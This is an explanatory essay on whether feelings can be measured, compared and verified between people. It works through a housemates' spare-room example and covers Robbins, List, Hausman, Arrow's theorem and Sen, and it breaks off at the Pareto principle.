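# Weighing Feelings That Cannot Be Measured, Compared or Verified

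## What it takes to weigh one person's feelings against another's

Interpersonal comparison of utility means comparing how good something is for one person with how good it is for another. Nurses do it when they decide who sees the doctor first, and governments do it when they route a road past one village to spare another. The subject belongs to moral philosophy and welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks policies by how well people fare under them. Feelings have no agreed unit, there is no agreed way to weigh one person's against another's, and no outsider can check whether a person reports them honestly.

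All of these difficulties arise in a small example. Ann, Ben and Cara share a house and must pick one use for its spare room. Each rates every possible use from 0 to 100 for how they would feel living with it.

| | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cara | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| Sum | 96 | 170 | 130 |

Music wins because of Ben. Ann and Cara alone would have chosen the quiet room, which got 96 points from them, against 80 for the workshop and 70 for music. The result therefore depends heavily on Ben's 100, and we can ask three different questions about it.

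The problem of measurement is that Ben's numbers may show only how he ranks the options, not how strongly he feels about them. Perhaps he gave his favourite, music, the top number, his least favourite the bottom one, and the workshop 50 because it came in the middle. In that case, he could have given music 55 instead of 100 without changing his ranking, but music's total would drop to 125 and the workshop would win.

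The problem of comparison is that Ben's score may not reflect more feeling than Ann's 50. Ann may save 100 for the birth of a child, while Ben gives 100 to a decent lunch. If one of Ben's points stands for a quarter as much feeling as one of Ann's or Cara's, his scores become 0, 25 and 12.5, the sums become 96, 95 and 92.5, and the quiet room has the highest total.

The problem of verification concerns whether a rating is sincere. Ben may expect to feel 55 about music but write 100, because he has worked out what the others will write and many ways of adding up ratings reward exaggeration.

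### Three problems that come apart

Difficulties in measuring, comparing and verifying feelings can each arise without the other two, so they are not a single problem about the privacy of the mind.

Ratings of feelings can be honest and comparable without being measurements that can be added. Suppose the residents agree that 0 means miserable, 50 means all right and 100 means delighted, and they all use the words honestly and in the same way. Then Ben with a music room is better off than Ann with a quiet one, since delighted is better than all right. But nobody has established that the step from all right to delighted is as big as the step from miserable to all right, or that the steps have any definite size at all, so the sum of 170 has no clear meaning.

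Suppose instead that each person's numbers perfectly match that person's own feelings, including the sizes of the differences between them, and that nobody lies. Ben's 0 and 100 might still stand for mild annoyance and mild pleasure, while Ann's 30 and 50 stand for misery and relief, so the only problem is that their numbers can't be compared. Even if feelings came in definite amounts with a common unit, Ben could write 100 while feeling 55, and Ann and Cara would have no way to know.

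A lie also differs from an honest mistake. Ben lies if he writes a number he doesn't believe, and he makes an honest mistake if he believes a number that doesn't match what he feels or will feel. He has never lived next to a drum kit, so he could write 100 in good faith and be sick of the noise within a fortnight. A perfect lie detector would miss this mistake, but it would flag a liar who happened to write the right number. The mistake is a failure of measurement and needs a different remedy, because removing every reward for exaggeration would not make Ben's forecast more accurate.

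### Feeling, preference, utility and well-being

A feeling is a state, such as pain, pleasure or distress, that only the person who has it experiences directly. A preference is a person's ranking of options, which may differ from how good each option would make them feel. Ann might feel best in a quiet house but still rank the music room first, because she thinks Ben has put up with enough.

There is some dispute about what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another, which explains what the person chooses. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, identifies preference with choice itself. If Ann votes for music, an economist who holds this theory concludes that she prefers music. Someone who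 holds the judgement view treats her vote as evidence of what she prefers, and that evidence may be misleading.

Utility is a number that represents how good an option is for a person. It can represent feeling or preference, and many confusions come from switching between the two meanings. In the table above, it represents feeling.

Well-being is a broader notion, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. It might consist in pleasant experience, in getting what one wants, or in having certain objective goods such as health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that comparisons between people are harder to justify if well-being is a matter of felt experience, which is open only to the person having it, than if it is a matter of satisfied desires or objective goods. Sceptics go further and deny that comparisons of feeling mean anything. Preferences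 can also rest on false information. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, favour an account of well-being based on "laundered" preferences, meaning what people would prefer if they were consistent and well enough informed. They leave open how much laundering is proper, which is itself a moral question.

### Three kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members spent seven years on the question and ended about as divided as they began, mostly over what "measurement" meant. To resolve the dispute, the psychologist Stevens (1946) argued in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measuring means assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. One can identify the kind of scale by how far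 one could change its numbers without losing information.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who beat whom, but not by how much. Any other numbers in the same order would give the same information.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps between numbers also carry information, although the zero is a convention. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the ratio changes in Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant, *x′ = ax + b*, loses no information.

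A ratio scale also has a true zero. Four kilos of flour is twice as much as two kilos, whether we measure it in kilos or pounds. We can change the unit, *x′ = ax*, but not move the zero.

If Ben's ratings are only ordinal, they give just the order of his preferences, and adding them to anyone else's treats ranks as amounts. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, averaging them was improper. He did not want to ban the practice, because it often led to fruitful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The example of the room supports him, since music stays ahead of the workshop as long as Ben rates it above 60. The residents can therefore use a rather crude scale, provided they know that music is worth at least ten points more to Ben than the workshop is.

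### Utility from choices between lotteries

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a way to infer an interval scale from choices between gambles, without using ratings. The utility on this scale represents preference, not feeling.

Cara's case will do. She likes the workshop best, then the quiet room, then music. Offer her a choice between the quiet room for certain and a lottery that yields the workshop with probability *p* and the music room otherwise. If *p* is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she takes the quiet room. Somewhere in between she no longer minds which she gets. Say that this happens at *p* = 0.6. Now set the utility of music at 0 and that of the workshop at 1. The quiet room must then be worth as much as the lottery:

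*u*(quiet) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The quiet room is six tenths of the way from her worst option to her best. Her original ratings of 40, 46 and 50 have the same spacing, so the two methods agree here. Only the spacing came from Cara, since the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice of numbers on a thermometer.

The calculation assumes that Cara values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain conditions (she can rank any two of them, her rankings never run in a circle, and a few more), then one can represent her as maximising that average. The theorem does not show that the result measures her feelings. If Cara dislikes gambling, her 0.6 will reflect her caution as well as her fondness for quiet.

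The method also doesn't compare her with Ben. Suppose he is indifferent between the workshop and an even chance of music or quiet. His utilities are then 0, 0.5 and 1, and hers are 0, 0.6 and 1. In the table his ratings span 100 points and hers span 10, but their choices between lotteries are no evidence for or against that difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who have identical preferences over three holidays and over every lottery among them. The options may range from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to quite bad for the other.

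Measuring each person's feelings more precisely does not make them comparable with another person's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain why. For any two options, changing the unit and zero of one person's scale can turn that person's two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order. So if a group ranks each pair of options using only people's utilities for that pair, interval scales without a common unit give it no more information than each person's ranking of the two options.

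### Which comparisons each moral view needs

"Comparing feelings" covers at least two things. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better or worse off than another, such as the claim that Ben with music is at least as well off as Ann with quiet, or *W*<sub>Ben</sub>(music) ≥ *W*<sub>Ann</sub>(quiet), where *W* is a person's well-being. A unit comparison compares the sizes of people's gains and losses. For example, moving from the workshop to music raises Ben's well-being by 50 and lowers Cara's by 10, so his gain is five times her loss. Ann is indifferent between the two, so the case for music over the workshop depends entirely on this unit comparison.

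If the residents want to maximise the sum, as classical utilitarianism requires, they need only comparable units. Suppose Cara turns out to be 100 points better off than her ratings suggest, whatever happens to the room. The sum for every option rises by 100, so music still has the highest total. Levels don't affect the choice because only differences between options count.

The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions should favour whoever is worst off, although he had in mind resources and liberties more than feelings. Applied to the ratings, his approach rules out the quiet room, which leaves Ben at 0. Music and the workshop both leave Ann at 30, so the tie is broken by comparing the second worst off, who is at 40 under music and 50 under the workshop. The workshop therefore wins. If Cara's hidden 100 points are added, Ben is second worst off under both options, at 100 under music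 and 50 under the workshop, and music wins. The verdict reverses because Cara's level has changed, even though everyone's gains and losses are the same. The size of the gaps, however, makes no difference under this approach. If Ben's 100 is cut to 55 in the original ratings, the workshop still wins, whereas the sum switches from favouring music to favouring the workshop.

Prioritarianism, a third family of views, adds up benefits but gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a standard form, in which one raises each person's well-being to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. With square roots, the totals for the room are 13.9 for quiet, 21.8 for music and 19.6 for the workshop. Ben's gain is large enough to give music the highest total even after it is discounted. This method needs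 units to establish how much each person gains and levels to establish how badly off each person is.

Adding up the square roots of people's well-being requires more than comparable levels and units. Suppose one plan leaves two people at 0 and 16 and another leaves both at 5. The square-root rule favours the equal plan, by about 4.5 to 4. Add 100 to everybody's number, which changes no comparison of levels or units, and the rule favours the unequal plan, by about 20.8 to 20.5. It therefore also requires a fixed zero, an agreed point at which well-being is nil. Blackorby and Bossert describe a different kind of priority rule that doesn't need the zero but does require the absolute size of the unit to be meaningful. They also report a theorem about rules that use only levels and units. If such a rule meets a handful of conditions, such as treating people impartially and counting it an improvement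 when someone gains and nobody loses, it must either follow the sum (ties aside) or put the worst off first. Priority to the worse off may well be the most attractive of these moral views, but it requires the most information about well-being.

Even people who refuse to maximise anything face conflicts between claims of the same kind, and may need to compare feelings to settle them. Many people do refuse, because they believe that Ben's enjoyment could never justify making Ann wretched, however large his number, or that promises and rights come before totals. But a person who has made two promises and can keep only one will want to know who would suffer more from the broken one. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, by the economist Friedman, gives the example of a parent whose children want different things, and who has to ask whether one child's pleasure would exceed the other's disappointment.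 Friedman concedes that people make such judgements rather badly, from faces and tones of voice. He also has no serious doubt that a stranger suffers more from being tortured to death than Friedman himself does from stubbing his toe. A resident could avoid comparison by tossing a coin for the room, or by giving it to whoever holds the lease, but only by accepting that how much anyone minds makes no difference.

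## The argument that feelings cannot be compared between people

*The Theory of Political Economy*, first published in 1871, contains one of the classic statements of doubt about comparing feelings between people. In it, the economist William Stanley Jevons held that the amount of a feeling is its intensity multiplied by its duration, so two days of the same happiness are worth twice as much as one. But he saw no way to compare the amounts in two different minds. He thought one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to pleasure and pain than another, and nobody could ever discover the difference as long as it held "in a like ratio in all directions".

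Jevons's economics did not require comparing different people's feelings. A man deciding whether to work an extra hour weighs his weariness against the pleasure he will get from what the pay buys, and other people's feelings matter only if they give him a motive. Utilitarianism does require the comparison, yet Jevons accepts it in the same chapter without explaining how to judge an action's effect on total happiness when one person gains and another loses. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had seen the difficulty too. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him comparing the addition of different people's happiness to adding "20 apples to 20 pears".

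The economist Lionel Robbins used this doubt to challenge a popular argument for redistribution. The argument starts from the premise that the more a person has of something, the less they value a little more of it. If this holds for income, a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided that production doesn't suffer. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) accepted the premise as a claim about one person's choices but objected to using it to compare the satisfaction of different people.

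If two economists disagree about which of two goods A prefers at certain prices, they can ask him, or offer him both and watch what he chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets as much satisfaction from £1,000 a year as B gets from £2,000, and A and B each claim to be the more satisfied, Robbins thought the economists have no further test to try. Analysing the men's blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as their inferiors. We could mock him or call his view hateful, but we could not prove him wrong, or prove that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction. Robbins was willing to assume equal capacity as a convenient convention, but he objected to economists who presented it as a scientific finding.

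His position was milder than its reputation. In a 1938 comment on a paper by the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their disagreement very slender, and an article in Mises Wire, an outlet of the Austrian school of economics, points out that he did not reject comparisons there as meaningless. Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951. He held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning", and on that premise he proved his theorem about the limits of rules for combining people's rankings.

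Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, notes that most economists came to reject comparisons of utility between people while governments went on with progressive taxation and national insurance. In his view, these policies presuppose such comparisons. When Vilfredo Pareto discussed distribution in a collectivist society, even he assumed that someone had solved the problem, though he held that one person's utility cannot be compared with another's. This is awkward for the sceptics but doesn't refute them, because one can defend a progressive tax on other grounds, such as social peace.

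### The argument in premises

These economists drew different conclusions, but we can reconstruct an argument that they largely share:

1. We know other people's feelings only through proxies, meaning observable things such as choices, words, faces and brain activity.
2. Any set of proxies fits many assignments of utility, and these disagree about who feels more.
3. Nothing else decides among the assignments.
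4. Therefore nothing decides who feels more.

Ben's ratings of the spare room show how one set of choices can fit many assignments of numbers. Dividing his numbers for quiet, music and the workshop by ten, to get 0, 10 and 5, doesn't change the order in which he ranks them. He is still indifferent between the workshop and an even chance of music or quiet, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10. His ranking of all other lotteries also stays the same, because the average value of every lottery is divided by ten too. No choice he could make would reveal which set of numbers is right, but the group's totals depend on which set is used.

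| How much feeling one of Ben's points stands for | Quiet room | Music room | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as one of Ann's or Cara's | 96 | 170 | 130 |
| A tenth as much | 96 | 80 | 85 |
| A thousand times as much | 96 | 100,070 | 50,080 |

If Ben's feelings are a tenth as strong as his ratings suggest, the quiet room wins and music comes last.

The argument depends on Jevons's condition about a like ratio in all directions, because a difference in strength stays hidden only if it applies to all of Ben's feelings alike. If only his feeling about music were a tenth as strong, music would fall to 10, below the workshop, and he would choose differently. Ben cannot settle the matter by being honest either, since he has never had anyone else's feelings to compare with his own.

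### What perfect evidence would show

Many assignments may fit the proxies only because our evidence is so thin. List (2002) examines this possibility in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* by imagining far better evidence than anyone is likely to have.

Knowing how each resident ranks every option does not let us compare levels or gains between people. Also knowing everyone's choices between lotteries still does not fix the unit or zero of each person's scale. Dividing all of Ben's ratings by ten, for example, changes only his unit.

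List then adds ideal proxies, which might be facial expressions, brain scans or, as the philosopher Waldner suggested in 1972, how spontaneously someone chooses when forced to. One proxy rises with how well off a person is, another with how much a person gains from moving from one state to another, and a third shows only whether a state is good, neutral or bad for the person. List assumes that everyone's readings are on a common scale and never conflict with their choices.

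A scanner that responds to gains might read 50 when Ben gets the music room instead of the workshop, and 10 when Cara gets the workshop instead of the music room. These readings don't show that Ben gains more from music than Cara loses. If Ben's brain produces ten points for every unit of feeling and Cara's produces one, he gains 5 units and she loses 10. However we rescale a person's feelings, the readings stay the same if we make the opposite change in how that person's feelings turn into readings.

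To exclude this, we have to assume that feeling turns into readings in the same way in everyone. Write *g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) for person *i*'s reading when *x* replaces *y*, and *u<sub>i</sub>* for that person's utility, which here represents feeling. List's condition is that

*g<sub>i</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = ψ(*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *u<sub>i</sub>*(*y*))

where ψ is the rule that converts feeling into readings. It has no subscript because it is the same for Ann, Ben and Cara. We don't need to know its exact shape, as long as larger gains produce larger readings. Suppose a better brand of coffee gives Ben the same reading of 10 that the workshop gives Cara. Their gains are then equal. If his choices between lotteries show that having music rather than the workshop is worth five times as much to him as the coffee, his gain from music is five times her loss.

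Similar assumptions about List's other proxies would let us compare people's levels, or distinguish people whose lives are good for them from people whose lives are bad for them. But no scanner could confirm any of these assumptions. To check whether two people's feelings produce readings in the same way, we would need to know their feelings independently of the readings.

So even ideal evidence leaves comparisons *underdetermined*, meaning that incompatible answers fit all of it. List distinguishes this from *indeterminacy*, in which there is also no independent fact that makes one of the answers correct. Nobody can now find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, but the question has a correct answer. The same question about Hamlet has none, because he is fictional and Shakespeare never said.

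The sceptical argument, if it works, puts Ben's feelings in the same position as Caesar's hair. To reach Arrow's conclusion that comparisons have no meaning, it needs the further premise that there is no fact where no possible evidence could settle the question. That premise is a contentious theory of meaning, and it fits badly with Jevons's remark that one mind "may, for what we know" be a thousand times more susceptible than another, which suggests an unknown truth. (He also wrote that no common denominator of feeling seems possible, so he may not have separated the two claims.) The difference matters to the residents because a guess about whose gain is larger can be right, and a careful guess better than a careless one, only if there is a fact to guess at.

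### Parsimony and the utility monster

The best-known reply is that simplicity, and not only proxies, can decide how two people's feelings compare. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, supposing a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". Waldner made a similar case. Scientists do rely on simplicity in this way. Physicists, for example, assume that all electrons have the same mass, although nobody has measured every one.

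Physicists have measured many electrons and found them alike, but nobody has ever measured two people's feelings against each other and found them equal. The philosopher Donald Davidson, quoted by List, put the sceptic's answer to Harsanyi and Waldner this way: "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". A sceptic need only decline to say that Ben's feelings are the same as Ann's, without claiming that they are weaker.

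Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, replies that we need only justified beliefs, not certain ones. In one example, ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, and we learn only that seven cut a longer red piece and three a longer blue piece. Coakley argues that we should believe the red pieces are longer in total, because we have no reason to give any student's information more weight than another's. One student may have cut more string than all the others combined, but we have no evidence of this, and that student may equally have cut less. Similarly, someone who knew only how the three residents rank the rooms could reasonably favour the workshop. It beats the quiet room by two to one and ties with music, and Cara ranks the quiet room between the workshop and music, while Ben ranks nothing between them.

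This seems right about what to believe when we know very little, but it doesn't establish how strong anyone's feelings are. Treating people without bias also doesn't single out one scale. We would treat people alike whether we gave equal weight to everyone's points or to everyone's whole range from worst to best. Coakley defends his principle both as good scientific method and as equal moral concern. If it rests on moral concern, Robbins would have little to object to, since he only denied that the assumption of equality was scientific.

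The utility monster, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974, is a harder test. The monster gains far more from anything it takes than other people lose by giving it up. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which would require us to sacrifice everything to the monster. The monster is also a problem for comparing feelings because it could look like everybody else. If Ben's feelings were a thousand times stronger than Ann's and he behaved just as he does now, the last row of the table would be correct.

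This possibility is hard to ignore, despite parsimony, because the numbers are so large. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Ben is a thousandfold monster and that otherwise he is ordinary. The expected weight of his feelings is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 times the weight of an ordinary person's. Coakley's principle deals with this better than a flat denial does, because we have just as much reason to suspect Ann or Cara. Their expected weights are therefore also about 11, and the order of the totals doesn't change.

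Assuming that everyone converts feeling into proxies in the same way gives no protection against a monster that shows its feelings openly. Someone who groans ten times as loudly as others, and whose scanner reading is ten times as high, will count as feeling more. Robbins's visitor could make the same claim for his caste if its members had grown up complaining bitterly about small discomforts. We would then need a reason to think that their upbringing had changed how they express feeling and not how much they feel, and parsimony alone cannot provide one. If the monster really does feel that much, the comparison has succeeded, but Nozick's objection to maximising the total remains.

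### Shared biology

Our similar bodies might give us the reason that parsimony does not. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain* (Sevilla, 2009) treats comparison as a case of the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can have objective knowledge of another person's subjective states. On this view, the sceptical argument may also rule out knowing that other people have feelings at all. A sceptic who is sure that Ben is in pain when he shuts his hand in a door has assumed that injuries and cries go with pain in Ben as they do in the sceptic. It is hard to see why that inference should be sound for the existence of pain but worthless for its strength. A sceptic can stay consistent by talking only about choices, but must then give up all claims about Ben's feelings, including the claim that he has any.

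People have much the same nerves and brain structures, so it is reasonable to expect similar injuries to hurt them to a similar degree. What List calls the realist view holds that feelings depend on physiological states in the same way in everyone, and that the assumption of equal conversion is true. That is probably too strong, since people's bodies differ and a few people never feel pain. Shared biology makes it hard to believe that a similar injury would hurt one ordinary person a thousand times as much as another, but it is much weaker evidence against a twofold difference.

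A rough similarity may still be enough for a particular decision. Music has the highest total as long as one of Ben's points stands for more than 0.26 of one of Ann's or Cara's. If the residents can rule out a rate that low, they can choose music without knowing the exact rate. Biology can help them compare how strongly people feel, but not how people use numbers. Ben could have nerves just like Ann's and still give 100 to a mild pleasure such as a decent lunch.

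People also rely on their similarity to others when they compare feelings by imagining themselves in someone else's place. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended this method as reliable. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (Rossi, 2014) concludes that, under certain conditions, it may leave room for a scientifically acceptable solution to the problem of comparing feelings. But the method works only as well as the two minds match. If Ann imagines Ben's evening at the drums as she would experience it, she will conclude that he is suffering, even if he is enjoying it.

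### Translation and agreed reference states

List accepts that evidence doesn't settle comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He develops a parallel with translation that Davidson had hinted at. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but with adjustments elsewhere in the dictionary it might also mean "undetached rabbit part". Quine held that no observation could decide between such translations. People still translate successfully because they use established conventions and a preference for simple dictionaries to choose between them. List suggests that we can likewise assume equal conversion, as a rule of simplicity, unless we find evidence against it.

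The parallel with translation shows that a practice can work even when evidence doesn't settle its rules, but it is less reassuring about fairness. Rival translations that fit everything a speaker says and does will serve a traveller equally well, so it hardly matters which we use. With Ben's feelings, however, the choice of scale decides who gets the room. A convention that determines who benefits needs a moral defence as well as a claim to simplicity. List is closer to Robbins here than he first appears, since both think comparison rests on an assumption that goes beyond the evidence. List argues that we can have good reasons for choosing that assumption.

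The residents could also break the tie by agreeing on reference states, which requires no proxies except choices. They might stipulate that moving from destitution to comfort is an equal gain for everybody, then use lotteries to measure other gains against it. Suppose that having music rather than the workshop is worth a hundredth of that gain to Ben, and that having the workshop rather than music is worth a fiftieth of it to Cara. Her loss from music is then twice his gain. If the residents also stipulate that everyone is equally well off in destitution and equally well off in comfort, they can compare levels of well-being too. List allows the reference states to differ from person to person, since what is comfortable for one person may be miserable for another.

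This method gives definite answers partly by stipulation. If Ben really does feel everything ten times as strongly as Cara does, the agreed scale does not show that difference. The residents might still think the method fair because it gives nobody extra weight for being sensitive. That would be a moral reason for using the scale, but it would not show that the scale measures feeling.

### Hausman's argument about preferences

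In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) argues that defining well-being as getting what one prefers, whatever one feels, leads to a different problem, which would remain even if we could read minds perfectly. On the view he attacks, the world satisfies a preference when it is as the person prefers, even if that person feels no satisfaction. Utility here represents preference and shows only how high the actual state of the world stands in a person's ranking.

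His first premise is that the only way to compare how well the world satisfies different people's preferences is the zero-one rule, which assigns everyone 1 at the top of their ranking and 0 at the bottom. His second is that this rule is unfair. His third is that a conception of well-being is tenable only if it permits ethically acceptable comparisons. He concludes that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences.

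Rankings without amounts allow very few comparisons. If Ann and Ben are both at the top of their rankings, neither could have their preferences satisfied any further, and if both are at the bottom, neither has any preferences satisfied. If both are somewhere in between, we can't tell who is higher. Counting the options above and below each person's position doesn't settle this, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options, for example on whether we treat a blue music room and a green one as one option or two. If we include lotteries among the options, there are infinitely many above and below any position in the middle.

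Utilities derived from choices between lotteries help only if they have an upper and a lower limit. The zero-one rule then gives each person's position between their own limits, which are set by the best and worst things that person has ever conceived, not the best and worst rooms on offer.

Hausman argues that if utility represents only preference satisfaction, Ben can't have less of it at his worst than Ann has at hers. The natural objection, that Ben's worst might be worse than Ann's, relies, he says, on some other idea of well-being, such as feeling. Defining utility this way also rules out the utility monster, since nobody can be more than completely satisfied.

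The rule gives strange results. Suppose that Ann and Ben lead equally pleasant lives in the same house. Ann has never imagined anything much better, so her life scores 0.9. Ben has spent years imagining a palace with a concert hall, so his scores 0.5. Under the rule, Ben is much worse off because he has a better imagination. Hausman regards this as a reason to abandon the preference view, not the rule.

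In a critical note with the same title, Weintraub (1996) argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also objects that his demand for ethically acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. If nobody can compare feelings, which is Jevons's problem, the same demand would rule out the view that well-being consists in pleasant experience. We would have to abandon that view too, or accept that a theory of well-being can be true without giving us usable comparisons.

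Hausman could reply that he objects to the preference view because it gives definite comparisons that are wrong, whereas a view based on feeling may simply leave the right ones unknown. But this reply depends on the claim that the preference view commits us to the zero-one rule. Weintraub also rejects that claim, and her objection to it is therefore the more important of the two.

Hausman has since suggested that policymakers can sometimes use preferences as evidence of well-being without assuming that well-being consists in satisfying them. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, objects that this doesn't justify choosing one measure of well-being over another when they disagree. Hausman's approach also makes preferences a proxy for well-being, like a grimace or a brain scan, so using them to compare two people again requires an assumption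 about how each person's preferences reflect their well-being.

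## What a group can decide with few comparisons or none

If the residents accept the sceptical argument, they can't weigh Ben's feelings against Ann's, but each of them can still rank the uses of the spare room. Suppose each prefers whichever use they expect to feel better with. Ann ranks the quiet room first, with music and the workshop tied. Ben ranks music first, then the workshop, then the quiet room. Cara ranks the workshop first, then the quiet room, then music.

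They could vote on the options two at a time. The workshop beats the quiet room by two to one, and the quiet room beats music by two to one. But the workshop only ties with music, because Ann doesn't mind which of the two she gets. If she came to like music slightly better, music would beat the workshop, and every option would lose to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.

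### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes far beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that turns people's rankings into one ranking for the group. In its modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, the procedure must meet five conditions:

1. It works for any rankings people might have.
2. It always yields a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
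3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. With only two, majority voting does.

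Independence is the hardest of the conditions to judge. The residents could break it by giving each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, and splitting the points for ties. The workshop then gets 3.5 points, the quiet room 3 and music 2.5. Now suppose Ben moves the quiet room up to second and Cara moves it down to last. Nobody has changed how they rank music against the workshop, but music now has 3.5 points and the workshop 2.5.

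Arrow defended independence partly by arguing that a society can observe people's preferences only among options it could actually have. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that this doesn't justify ignoring options that are available. In the 2000 American presidential election, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were as observable as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore, but under independence, a society can't use them to rank Bush against Gore. Like Nader, the quiet room is an available option, since the residents could choose it.

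The group could instead give up the first condition, if its members' preferences happen to fit a certain pattern. From quietest to noisiest, the uses are quiet, workshop and music. If Ann came to prefer the workshop to music, each resident would have a favourite on this line and would like the other options less the further they were from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people with such preferences always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Cara is in the middle, so the workshop would win, and it would get the same votes even if it made Ben miserable.

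### Why strength of feeling within each person is not enough

Arrow's procedures use no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when this information is added, if we still can't compare one person's feelings with another's.

Ben rates music 100 and the workshop 50, while Cara rates them 40 and 50. If nothing fixes the unit or zero of one person's scale relative to the other's, we can multiply Ben's ratings by 0.02 and add 49, which gives 51 and 50. We can also multiply Cara's by 5 and subtract 200, which gives 0 and 50. Ben's gain from music now looks tiny and Cara's loss looks large, although each scale carries the same information. The group's ranking of the two options must therefore be the same for both sets of numbers.

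Such rescaling can give the gap any size, and independence prevents the group from looking at a third option. The group can therefore use only which option each person prefers, and Arrow's theorem applies again. The argument fails without independence, because the quiet room could then help to fix the size of the gap, for example by letting us measure it as a share of each person's whole range.

Sen (1999) points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Arrow's conditions do become compatible once we can compare different people's levels of well-being, even if we know only who is better off and not by how much.

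An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why levels matter. Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and a proposed transfer from Peter to Paul pleases Paul and annoys Peter. Then reverse their fortunes, so that Paul is the rich one, and propose a transfer from Peter to Paul again. Paul is in favour and Peter against, just as before. A rule that considers only their preferences must approve both transfers or neither. A rule that also considers who is worse off can approve the first and reject the second. (Arrow's independence condition does allow a group to treat the cases differently because of facts other than preferences, such as who has the money.)

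List considers eight combinations of what might be measurable and comparable. Rules that meet Arrow's conditions exist in exactly those cases where at least one of three things can be compared between people: levels, units, or a zero line, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

| What is comparable between people | Rules this allows | Choice for the room |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, however well we measure each person's strength of feeling | Only dictatorship, under Arrow's conditions | Depends on who dictates |
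| Levels | Worst off first | Workshop |
| Units | Highest sum | Music |
| Levels and units | Worst off first, or highest sum | Workshop or music |
| A shared zero, with each person's gains measured from it in that person's own unit | Highest product of gains | Music |
| Levels, units and a shared zero | All of the above except dictatorship, and priority rules such as adding square roots | Workshop or music |

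Comparing levels is not enough to justify favouring the worst off. We also need a moral reason to look at the bottom of the distribution and not the top. Blackorby and Bossert report that if a rule uses only levels, is impartial between people, counts a gain for everyone as an improvement and never reacts sharply to tiny changes, it must judge every option by the person in one fixed position, whether worst off, best off or somewhere between. Judging by the best off would select music, because of Ben's 100.

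There is also a moral case against using units alone. Sen gives the example of someone who, perhaps because of a disability, gets less enjoyment than others from any given income. Maximising the sum of enjoyment would give that person a smaller share, because the money produces more enjoyment elsewhere. A rule based only on gains and losses cannot account for the fact that the person was already worse off.

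### What everyone can agree on

Arrow's third condition is a version of the Pareto principle, which requires no comparisons. In the principle's weak form, one option is better than another if everybody gains from it, while in the strong form it is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. After Robbins attacked comparisons, economists based what they called the new welfare economics on this principle.

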